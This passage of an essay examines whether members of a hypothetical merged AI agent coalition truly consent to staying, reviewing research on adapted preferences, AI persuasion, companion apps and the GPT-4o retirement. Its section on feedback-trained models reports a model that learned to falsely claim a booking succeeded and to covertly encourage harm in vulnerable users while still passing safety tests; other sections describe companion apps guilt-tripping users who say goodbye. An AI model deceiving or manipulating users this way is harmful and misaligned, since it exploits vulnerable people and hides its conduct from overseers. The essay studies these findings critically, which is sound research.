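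People in the paid group gained about an hour a day on average. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and reported slightly higher well-being. They could all go back after the four weeks, and most did. But several weeks later they were using the Facebook app about 22 per cent less than the comparison group, or 11 minutes less a day. Nine weeks after the experiment ended, 5 per cent still had their accounts deactivated. The paid group also valued Facebook less than before.

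The researchers had in effect closed one option for a month and then reopened it, which is close to what Elster's reversibility test requires. If people cared less about Facebook during those weeks only because they could not have it, their interest should have returned when they could. For many it returned only partly, which suggests that they had learned something about life without Facebook, had lost a habit, or both. Elster's warning about addiction applies here in reverse, since a month away might break a habit without teaching people anything.

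All these users had always been free to leave Facebook, but hardly any had. Many valued it less after a month without it, so their earlier wish to keep using it came partly from not having tried the alternative. If the same is true of a merged agent's members, an exit that is always open does not guarantee that their wish to stay is well informed.

The experiment excluded everyone who asked for $102 or more, who were presumably the most attached to Facebook or the most dependent on it. Their counterparts in the coalition would be the members we most want to know about. Facebook is also easier to give up than a merged agent would be. Someone who deactivates an account loses contact with some friends and groups, but their bills still get paid and they keep their money and medical records.

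### Staying because everyone else stays

A person can stay, and ask for a lot of money to leave, without having adapted at all. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) showed this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, which studied college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They first asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks while other students kept using theirs. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By economists' usual reasoning, the students were therefore better off with the platforms than without them.

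The researchers then asked students how much they would value having everyone at their university, themselves included, deactivate their accounts together. Users were willing to pay an average of $28 for this on TikTok and $10 on Instagram. Many wanted to be on the platform only because the others were, and would have preferred a world without it.

Unlike the fox, these students still knew what they would have preferred, but they could not get it alone. Something similar could happen in a coalition that had grown until it made most of the deals in a city. Mara might stay because an independent delegate could no longer find anyone to bargain with, but still wish that the coalition had never formed.

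If asked whether she would leave if leaving were free and easy, Mara would say no, just as an adapted member would, so her answer would not show that she is in the students' position. Reopening the exit for her alone would not show it either, because she would stay and seem to pass the reversibility test. To find out, researchers would have to ask whether she would be glad if all the members got their own delegates back at once.

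### East Germans after reunification

Four weeks is short compared with the decades that members might belong to a coalition. The best-known evidence on what happens after a very long closure comes from Germany, which was divided for over forty years and reunited in 1990. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) used a large German household survey that asked people in 1997 and again in 2002 whether they favoured state or private responsibility for their financial security when they were ill, unemployed or old.

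People who had lived in East Germany wanted the state to do considerably more than West Germans did, even when the researchers compared people with similar incomes and other characteristics. The difference was larger among older East Germans, who had spent more of their lives under communism. It shrank between the two surveys, and Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that if it kept shrinking at the same rate, East and West Germans would hold the same views in about 20 to 40 years. Most of the convergence came from people changing their minds, and the rest from older people dying and younger ones growing up.

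The division of Germany was a better natural experiment than most, because people in the two parts had lived in one country before the war, and most of those who grew up in the East had no say in living there. The results still have several possible explanations. East Germans might have adapted to a state that provided for them, or learned from experience that they liked it. Their government also controlled their schools and newspapers, so their preferences formed under deliberate influence. Some may also have wanted more help from the state in 1997 because the Eastern economy was doing badly, and statistical adjustments can only partly account for that.

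The survey did not ask people whether they wanted East Germany back. Someone could be delighted that the border was open and still think the state should pay for their old age. Similarly, Mara could leave the coalition and still expect someone else to read her contracts.

### How long a lost wish takes to return

If these studies are roughly right, people's attitudes can begin to shift towards what they have without anyone persuading them. In the poster experiment, telling people that their choice was final and waiting fifteen minutes was enough. The evidence that a coalition member's wish to leave would disappear is weaker, because the experiments measured how people excused a country, judged a law and ranked a poster. The social media studies did measure willingness to leave, and many of the students in them still had a wish to leave that they could not act on alone.

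Whether a lost wish to leave comes back once the exit reopens is less clear. After a month away from Facebook, most people returned to it but used it less. Over the twelve years after reunification, East Germans' views moved towards those of West Germans but did not reach them. No study has opened an exit for people who had stopped wanting to leave and recorded when they wanted to leave again.

A slow return is a problem for the reversibility test because the test has to end sometime. If the gap between East and West Germans closes at a steady pace over 20 to 40 years, only 2.5 to 5 per cent of it disappears in the first year. An inspector who checked after one year would see almost no change and might conclude that the preferences were learned.

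To illustrate the same difficulty with invented numbers, suppose an exit reopens and all 1,000 coalition members who had adapted to its closure know it. Each year, one in ten of those who still prefer to stay recovers the wish to leave. After five years, about 410 have recovered it and 590 still say they want to stay. By the inspector's method, those 590 look the same as members who stay because they have learned that the coalition serves them well.

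Waiting longer helps only up to a point. Over five years the coalition's terms may improve or worsen, independent delegates may become cheaper, and Mara will have learned a lot about both. If she then changes her mind, the inspector cannot tell whether an old wish has returned or she has formed a new one for good reasons. Comparing her with similar members whose exit had never closed would help, because they would live through the same changes. This comparison is possible only if the coalition kept the exit open for some members throughout.

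If a member wants to leave soon after the exit reopens, that is fairly good evidence that her wish to stay depended on the exit being closed, although, as with Gilbert and Ebert's students, an open choice also makes people more critical of what they have. If she still wants to stay, that is much weaker evidence that her preference was never adapted. This evidence is weakest in the first years, when a yearly renewal would be most likely to count it.

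## Experiments on AI influence over attitudes and wants

In the experiments on closed exits, people adjusted to a restriction without anyone trying to persuade them. A merged agent could try to persuade its members every day and would also write much of what they read. Several research groups have measured how much an AI system can change people's attitudes, mostly on political questions, by talking to them or helping them write.

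These experiments measure three kinds of outcome. A belief is about what is true, such as that a new delegate takes six months to set up. An attitude is a judgement for or against something, such as the view that most people are better off without a delegate of their own. A want is a desire, such as the wish to keep using a system. Each can change without the others. Mara could wrongly believe that a delegate takes six months to set up and still want one as much as before, or she could disapprove of the coalition and still dread a week without it.

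Factual judgements seem fairly easy to change. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people decided whether twelve faces looked more sad or more happy overall, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed. Following an adviser on a hard question is sensible if one has no reason to suspect bias, and it need not change what one wants.

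### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Many later studies build on *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an AI assistant that suggested how to continue the text, and the researchers had secretly set it to favour or criticise social media. People with an assistant argued for its side about twice as often as people who wrote alone.

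The assistant also affected people's stated opinions. In a survey later in the same session, 45 per cent of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the opposite direction. These effects are small, but the task took only six minutes on average. Participants were not surveyed again on a later day, so the effects may have worn off the same day.

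Few people noticed the assistant's bias or its influence on them. Only 10 per cent found its suggestions unbalanced when it shared their view, compared with 30 per cent when it opposed their view. In the opposed group, only about a fifth thought it had influenced their argument. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only at the end, after the assistant had slightly affected what they remembered.

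Laziness explains part of the effect on the posts, since people who wrote quickly followed the assistant more. But participants wrote most of their sentences without help, and the assistant affected even participants who took four to six minutes. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), researchers still don't understand in detail how such suggestions bring new ideas into people's writing.

In March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues at Cornell University published a larger study with 2,582 participants (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*). They asked about several contentious issues, including the death penalty, and again gave some people biased suggestions. According to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, attitudes moved towards the AI's side even among people who used none of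 its text. The article does not give the size of the shift or mention any follow-up.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also found that the suggestions changed attitudes more than a plain list of the same arguments did, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. If that holds more widely, a merged agent might influence Mara more by helping her write than by sending her a briefing. For example, if the yearly renewal form asks for her reasons and the agent offers to complete her sentences, she could reject every suggestion and still drift towards the agent's view.

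### Whether a warning helps

Scientific American quotes Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing studies, as saying that the team warned people about the bias before or after the task and that "nothing helped". Other experiments suggest that whether warnings help depends on the kind of warning and on what the AI is trying to change.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A misleading AI-generated article influenced their reasoning regardless of whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. An advance warning made them trust AI-generated information less in general, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A short disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the article's claims afterwards reduced its influence.

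By contrast, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting people's misconceptions when those people thought it was biased against their political party. A warning may work better when it gives people an opponent to distrust, which a general notice that AI can be biased does not do. This study also measured beliefs, whereas Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes. Distrust may also lead people to reject true statements, which in this case meant keeping a misconception.

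Mara would therefore probably gain little from a disclaimer at the bottom of every briefing that the agent might be biased. Hearing that one provider can set up a delegate within a week would help her more. But whoever corrects a briefing has to know what it left out, which is harder than spotting a false sentence.

### AI against expert persuaders

Writing assistants influence people incidentally, whereas *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems instructed to persuade with skilled human persuaders. Its four experiments had 6,923 participants, not counting the persuaders. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

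| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, in points, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many then spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, but this didn't reliably make them more persuasive. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

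The AI systems seem to have outperformed the debaters by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people were persuaded than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell whether a persuader was making things up.

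Each person heard only one side, as Mara would if all her information came from the merged agent. The agent could also send her far more claims than she could check. These claims could all be true, since the agent could choose from thousands of facts about the coalition.

Nearly all of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who rated the proposals again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, though the decline is so large that this hardly matters.

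The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to an AI gave 21 pence more on average, and people who had talked to a professional canvasser gave 7 pence more. When the researchers offered them a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on donations. The experiment shows that AI can affect actions as well as stated attitudes, at least when little money is involved, but it does not show that anyone wanted to keep using the AI.

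The fading eases the worry that one conversation could permanently change what Mara wants. It is less reassuring about her yearly decision, because she reads the agent's briefing just before she answers. An effect that lasts a week would be enough to get a "stay" from her every year, even if she spent the rest of the year wishing she had left.

Studies disagree about how much personalisation increases persuasion, so it is unclear whether knowing its members well would make a merged agent more persuasive than these systems. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study, which found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, with a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, which found only small effects from personalisation.

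### Wanting an AI system and liking it

A wish to stay in a coalition is closer to a wish to keep using a product than to an opinion about policy. Research on addiction distinguishes wanting something (the drive to seek it out or continue with it) from liking it (the pleasure it gives). The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that he enjoys less every year. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations with an AI could also separate wanting from liking.

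The researchers recruited 2,028 British adults, who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. To vary how far the AI sought a relationship, they used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations, whose strength they could adjust. The settings ranged from a cold, formal AI to one that joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings, to emotional topics or British politics, and to an AI with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

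At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging than before and the others more so. People also felt less understood over the weeks, especially by the relationship-seeking versions.

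Wanting developed differently. Every week people rated how sad they were that their conversations were over. This sadness averaged 6 points higher over the month with the warm versions. It rose in all groups, by about 2 points a week on average, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. At the end, people who had used a warm version also rated themselves about 6 points more likely to seek an AI's company in future, adjusted for their answers at the start.

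For most participants, wanting and liking moved in the same direction. But 23 per cent grew sadder at separation while their enjoyment declined, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When they compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a cold one, the estimate was one more for every 11. The classification depends only on whether each person's scores were rising or falling, so it includes people whose feelings barely changed as well as people who were becoming attached.

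Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI. Some of it could have been reactance, as when people wanted a record more after learning they could not have it. The participants were also about to lose a paid routine that nearly all of them said they had enjoyed.

Several other results were null or hard to interpret:

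- The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after a month. The estimate for emotional health was zero, and the data rule out all but very small effects in either direction.
- People did not find the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.
- Giving the AI a memory made people see it as slightly more like a friend, but did not make it more appealing.
- In a separate study, 1,506 people talked to an AI in one session only. The warm versions had no detectable effect on their wish for AI company a month later.
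- At the end of the four weeks, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. They were no more likely to do so with the warm versions on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

The participants who wanted the AI more while enjoying it less are unlike the fox, who stops wanting the grapes because he cannot have them. If this happened to Mara, she might renew every year and be a little less satisfied each time. Elster's remarks on addiction would then apply to her better than his account of adaptation, and allowing her to leave might make no difference.

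The Transmitter describes experiments in which people trusted responses from a sycophantic AI (one that flatters users or agrees with them) more than other responses and were more likely to return to them. People often called these models "objective" or "fair", even when the models only repeated the users' own views. A member could therefore return to an agent because it agreed with her while sincerely believing that she valued its impartiality.

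Kirk and colleagues' trial and these sycophancy experiments are directly relevant to the wish to keep using a system. The writing and persuasion studies are relevant only if people's wants follow their attitudes. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss every week whether they were willing to continue in the study, which is quite close to asking a coalition member to stay, but they left those results for a separate paper.

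### Models that learned which users to manipulate

In all these experiments, researchers decided how the AI would behave. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn on its own to manipulate people if it was rewarded for pleasing them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly trained it on approving and disapproving ratings from other language models that played the users.

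The model became manipulative within a few rounds. It was acting as a booking assistant with a tool that always failed, and the simulated users disliked hearing about the error. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway, for instance because of the weather in New York. A merged agent could treat Mara's wish to leave similarly. If leaving is awkward to arrange and members give poor ratings when they hear this, the agent may learn to ask whether she really wants to go.

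Williams and colleagues then made most of the users independent in conversations modelled on therapy. The rest were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded it for encouraging harmful things they wanted to do, such as taking drugs. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of the total, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

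Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, so it might have falsely reassured a developer. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes left the trained model with subtler forms of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

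In a coalition of 10,000, 2 per cent would be 200 people. An inspector who read the records of 50 randomly chosen members would miss all 200 more than a third of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). Most members could also truthfully report that the agent had always been honest with them.

The experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often this happens with real people. The researchers wrote the clues to each user's weakness into the descriptions, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. The model was also much smaller than those in use today. A more capable model might be better at recognising vulnerable users, though it might also start with stronger safeguards.

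Williams and colleagues had assumed that some users reward an AI for behaviour that does not serve them, and later work with real people makes this part of the mechanism more plausible. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on people's judgements of single conversations, which is when a relationship-seeking AI appeals most. Their trial suggests that such ratings overestimate how much people will enjoy the AI a month later. They also found that making their model warmer made it much more sycophantic, and experiments described in The Transmitter suggest that people come back for sycophancy. So users who are neither gullible nor unusually dependent may also reward some of this behaviour. None of this shows that a model trained on real ratings would single out vulnerable users.

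### From short sessions to years

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study spent a total of two or three hours in their daily conversations over the month. If Mara talked to the merged agent for ten minutes a day, she would spend about 600 hours with it over ten years. Nobody knows how to extrapolate from a few hours to 600, and the existing results allow very different guesses.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 1.9 points of attitude change remained several months after a conversation. If Mara had one such conversation a year and the remaining changes added up, her attitude would have moved by 19 points after ten years. If each conversation only restored what the previous one had achieved, the lasting change would still be about 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

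Influence could also weaken with time. People tired of the warm AI within weeks, and Mara might learn to skim her briefings. She would also notice if the agent praised its deals while her bills went up, whereas most people can be wrong about a policy proposal for years without being harmed by it. But people became sadder about parting from the warm AI even as they tired of it, so boredom alone might not make her leave.

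The participants also returned to their ordinary lives after every session. They read other news, talked to friends, and heard from people who disagreed with the AI, which may be part of the reason the persuasion wore off. A merged agent that selected most of what Mara read would keep influencing her between conversations, and could leave out much of what might otherwise have changed her mind back. To measure that effect, researchers would have to let one AI system curate people's information for years and compare them with similar people who chose their own. Such a trial would be expensive, and an ethics committee might well reject it.

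## Records of deployed assistants and companion apps

Nobody has run a trial that lasts for years, but many people have used AI assistants and companion apps for a long time. Researchers can study what these people do when they try to leave, or when a company withdraws a system. This has an advantage over most experiments because these are real users who started for their own reasons. The drawback is that they were not randomly assigned to use the systems.

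Mara might stay in the coalition because it is her best option, she would lose too much by leaving, she is wrong about life outside, or her preference has adapted. A record of real users is useful to the extent that it helps us tell these reasons apart.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

A companion app lets people chat with an AI character that acts as a friend, partner or confidant. Many users say goodbye before closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 23 per cent of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of conversations in two newer collections. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and still has time to reply, and most companion apps earn more when people stay.

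The researchers then tested how six popular apps reply when a user says goodbye. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a prepared goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app. The paper's abstract calls these exchanges "real farewells", but no human user took part. The replies came from the apps themselves, so the test shows what the apps can send after a few minutes with a new user, but not how often someone who has talked to the same character for a year receives such a reply.

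Two of the authors read every reply and marked the manipulative ones. These made up 59 per cent of replies on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. Flourish, an app for mental well-being, sent none. The paper's headline average of 37.4 per cent excludes Flourish and would be about 31 per cent with it included.

De Freitas and colleagues had expected Flourish to differ from the other five apps. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium add-ons. One app is too few to show that the business model caused the difference, but it shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay.

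The researchers also don't know whether the other companies intended any of this. They talked to popular characters on three of the apps, and Character.ai advertises that its users create the characters. Some of the clinging may therefore come from a character that somebody wrote as a jealous lover, or from a model imitating how people talk in fiction.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

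| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| The character will suffer if abandoned | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| A demand for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| A hint of something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
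| The character physically holds the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used several tactics. A sixth tactic, in which the character ignored the goodbye, made up 3 per cent and was not part of the experiments.

All five replies kept people longer, but not because people expected to enjoy the conversation more. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43 per cent were polite about it, including some whose character had just grabbed them by the arm.

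The hint was the most effective tactic and caused no detectable resentment. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were no more inclined to give up the app. A company that looked only at complaints and cancellations would therefore have no reason to remove it. Part of its effect probably comes from ordinary conversational habit, since "one more thing" invites an answer, unlike "goodbye and take care."

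These results provide little evidence about adaptation. Most of the people who wrote back still wanted to leave, and they had said goodbye only because the researchers told them to. The tactics made leaving slightly harder by making it feel rude or suggesting that the user was about to miss something. These are small versions of Mara's second and third reasons for staying. If the merged agent answered her request to leave by mentioning one more deal, she might lose two minutes. That would matter only if the deadline for leaving was midnight, or if the agent did it every time she asked.

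People may also stay on the real apps for innocent reasons. A lonely person may like to hear that someone will miss them, and De Freitas and colleagues found earlier that AI companions can reduce loneliness. Loneliness cannot explain the differences in the experiment, because the researchers assigned the replies at random. But the test of the six apps had no human users, so it cannot show whether the people who normally receive these replies mind them.

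### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Companion apps are built for attachment, whereas most people use general assistants for work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that one such assistant, Anthropic's Claude, was weakening people's judgement. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that

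- their beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
- their value judgements are not authentically their own, or
- their actions do not fit their values.

A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, or whether a conversation was the kind that could have one of these effects. For example, Claude might confirm someone's delusion, rule on whether their partner is a bad person, or write a break-up message for them to send word for word. The researchers also recorded conditions that could make harm more likely, including emotional attachment and dependency.

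Anthropic gives approximate rates in its own summary of the study:

| What the conversation showed | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential to distort beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Potential to distort value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Potential to distort actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
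| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |

In the severe cases of dependency, people said they could not get through the day without Claude, or asked it whether to shower or eat first. The potential for disempowerment was concentrated in personal matters. It was rated moderate or severe in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software.

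The table gives rates per conversation, and the researchers could not follow anyone from one conversation to the next. The share of users affected is lower than these rates if a few people talk to Claude in this way every day, and higher if many people do it once in a bad week.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, and in about 1 in 5,600 a user seemed to have done something that did not fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages written by Claude, and regretted it at once. The researchers found no clear case of distorted value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user noticed it and said so in the same conversation.

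A separate analysis of approval used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Approval was below average when there were signs that someone's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, but it was still above average when someone had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

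Nobody rated the same conversation twice, so these ratings don't show that people liked the advice at first and regretted it after following it. The lower ratings come from other conversations, which contained signs that the user had already acted. Those signs often included expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected. The finding about false beliefs is more informative, because it suggests that people can be misled, act on the false belief and remain satisfied. If the merged agent convinced Mara that independent delegates cheat their principals, her satisfaction rating might go up.

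Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on human preferences would encourage such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt Claude into it and used a preference model, which developers use in training to score answers, to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each prompt. The rate of disempowering answers did not change much. Such training might therefore not teach an agent to take over Mara's judgement, but it would not reliably prevent this either.

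Anthropic was studying its own product. Two of the four authors work there, and Claude models did most of the classification. In a check, the main classifier was within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Outsiders cannot read the conversations, but the researchers published their prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis. A company that only wanted to reassure people would probably not have reported that users like the worrying conversations. The rates are still better treated as rough estimates from an interested party.

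The definition used by Sharma and colleagues also leaves out much of what could go wrong in a coalition. They hold that someone can be empowered in almost any situation, even in prison, as long as they see it accurately and act on their own values. If the merged agent hid the one-week provider from Mara, she would count as disempowered because she would have a false belief. If all the independent providers had closed and she knew it, she might not count as disempowered, although she could no longer leave. They also do not treat losing a skill as disempowering in itself, whereas Sen and Nussbaum would worry if Mara could no longer run her own affairs.

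The study can therefore reveal false beliefs, and its dependency category covers people who would lose a lot by stopping. It is very unlikely to reveal an adapted preference, because people rarely mention things they have stopped wanting.

The innocent explanation is plausible for many of these conversations. About 1 in 300 involved someone in severe difficulty, such as bereavement or an abusive relationship, and these people may have relied on Claude because they were already struggling. In about a quarter of the cases of moderate or severe dependency, the person's other sources of support had collapsed. Someone with nobody else to ask may be better off asking Claude, and may give it a thumbs up because it helped.

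### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and most users lost access. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as coming up with creative ideas, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. In the same statement, on 29 January, it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. TechRadar reported renewed anger, but this time the model did not return.

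In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion and 13 per cent described depending on it for work, with some overlap. Lai also cites press coverage, including a report that a student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". One user who called their companion Rui wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

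Other users had more ordinary complaints. In the comments that *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected after the switch, one person had cried all morning over a lost bond, while another said the new model reasoned badly and contradicted itself. The old model may simply have been better for what some people wanted. But *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites earlier research in support of treating the protest as grief over an attachment rather than a rational assessment of the new model's abilities. The same person could easily have grieved for the old model and also found it more useful.

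All four reasons for staying are possible here, but the evidence for them is uneven. People who preferred GPT-4o's writing lost a better option. People who had built their work around its habits had real difficulty switching. Some may have been wrong about GPT-5, since they condemned it within hours of trying it. Adaptation is the least likely reason, because other chatbots had been available all along.

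However, some users may not have thought of other chatbots as alternatives. Lai found few posts about moving to another service and suggests that people who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o could not imagine taking it elsewhere. Mara could come to see the merged agent the same way. A list of excellent independent delegates would then do little to change her mind, because none of them would be the one that knows her.

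The protesters also behaved more like people who had lost a freedom than like the fox. They wanted the model more once it was gone, and many complained about losing the choice as well as the model. Of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 16 (52 per cent) also mentioned rights or consent, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the experiments in which people resisted a restriction that might still be reversed. OpenAI had not ruled out a reversal, and the protest led it to restore the model.

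Five months after OpenAI withdrew and then restored GPT-4o, hardly anyone was using it, but the figure of 0.1 per cent is hard to interpret. Perhaps most people had tried the newer models and found them as good or better. But GPT-4o was no longer the default, and only subscribers had got it back. If the figure is a share of all ChatGPT users, many of them could not have chosen GPT-4o. Wu adds that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. The restored option was therefore not quite the same for the users most attached to GPT-4o.

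The posts cannot show how common any of these feelings were. Lai's came from just 381 accounts. Wu collected 61,846 posts over eight months and found a similar mixture of attachment, practical needs and complaints about how OpenAI had handled the change. But posts tagged #keep4o come mostly from people who want to keep GPT-4o.

The case shows that users who are attached to a system can affect whether a company is able to withdraw it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers this a safety concern in itself. If a regulator found that a merged agent had been misleading its members and ordered its provider to shut it down, the members might be the first to protest, and some would be right that they were about to lose something valuable.

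### What these users would have wanted otherwise

Suppose a woman tells Claude she cannot get through the day without it. Claude may have created the need it now meets if she used to talk to her sister every evening and gradually stopped. But if she had been alone for years, Claude may have been her only help. The transcript could be identical in both cases, because it begins after the part of her life that would distinguish them.

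Comparing her with people who do not use Claude would not solve the problem, since lonely people may be more likely to start using it. Kirk and colleagues' randomised trial avoided this selection bias, but it lasted only a month and all the participants had agreed to talk to an AI. It therefore cannot show how several years of use affect someone who would otherwise not have used one.

The records also stop covering people once they leave. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps have trouble keeping users long-term, so those who remain after a year are an unusual group. They may be the people the app suits best or those who find it hardest to stop. A coalition would have the same problem if it surveyed only its current members. If nearly everyone in Mara's city had joined, there would be few people outside the coalition to compare her with, so it would be hard to tell what she might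 have wanted if she had kept her own delegate.

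## Whether consent from an adapted preference is valid

Suppose an inspector could somehow establish that Mara once wanted to leave the coalition and now wants to stay because of what the merged agent has shown her. The inspector still would not know whether her yearly "stay" counts as consent.

### Why consent matters

Consent can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. If Mara agrees, the coalition may hold her money and bargain in her name, but without her agreement it would be keeping someone else's property. Enoch thinks people have this power because a life is better, other things being equal, when the person living it makes the important decisions. A person would have little control over her life if her agreement made no difference to what others could rightly do with her body or belongings.

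He distinguishes two values that are both called autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter, and nonalienation, which is having one's own values and deep commitments determine it. The two usually go together, but if the merged agent renewed Mara's membership without asking her, in a year when she would gladly have said yes, it would violate her sovereignty even though the result fitted her values.

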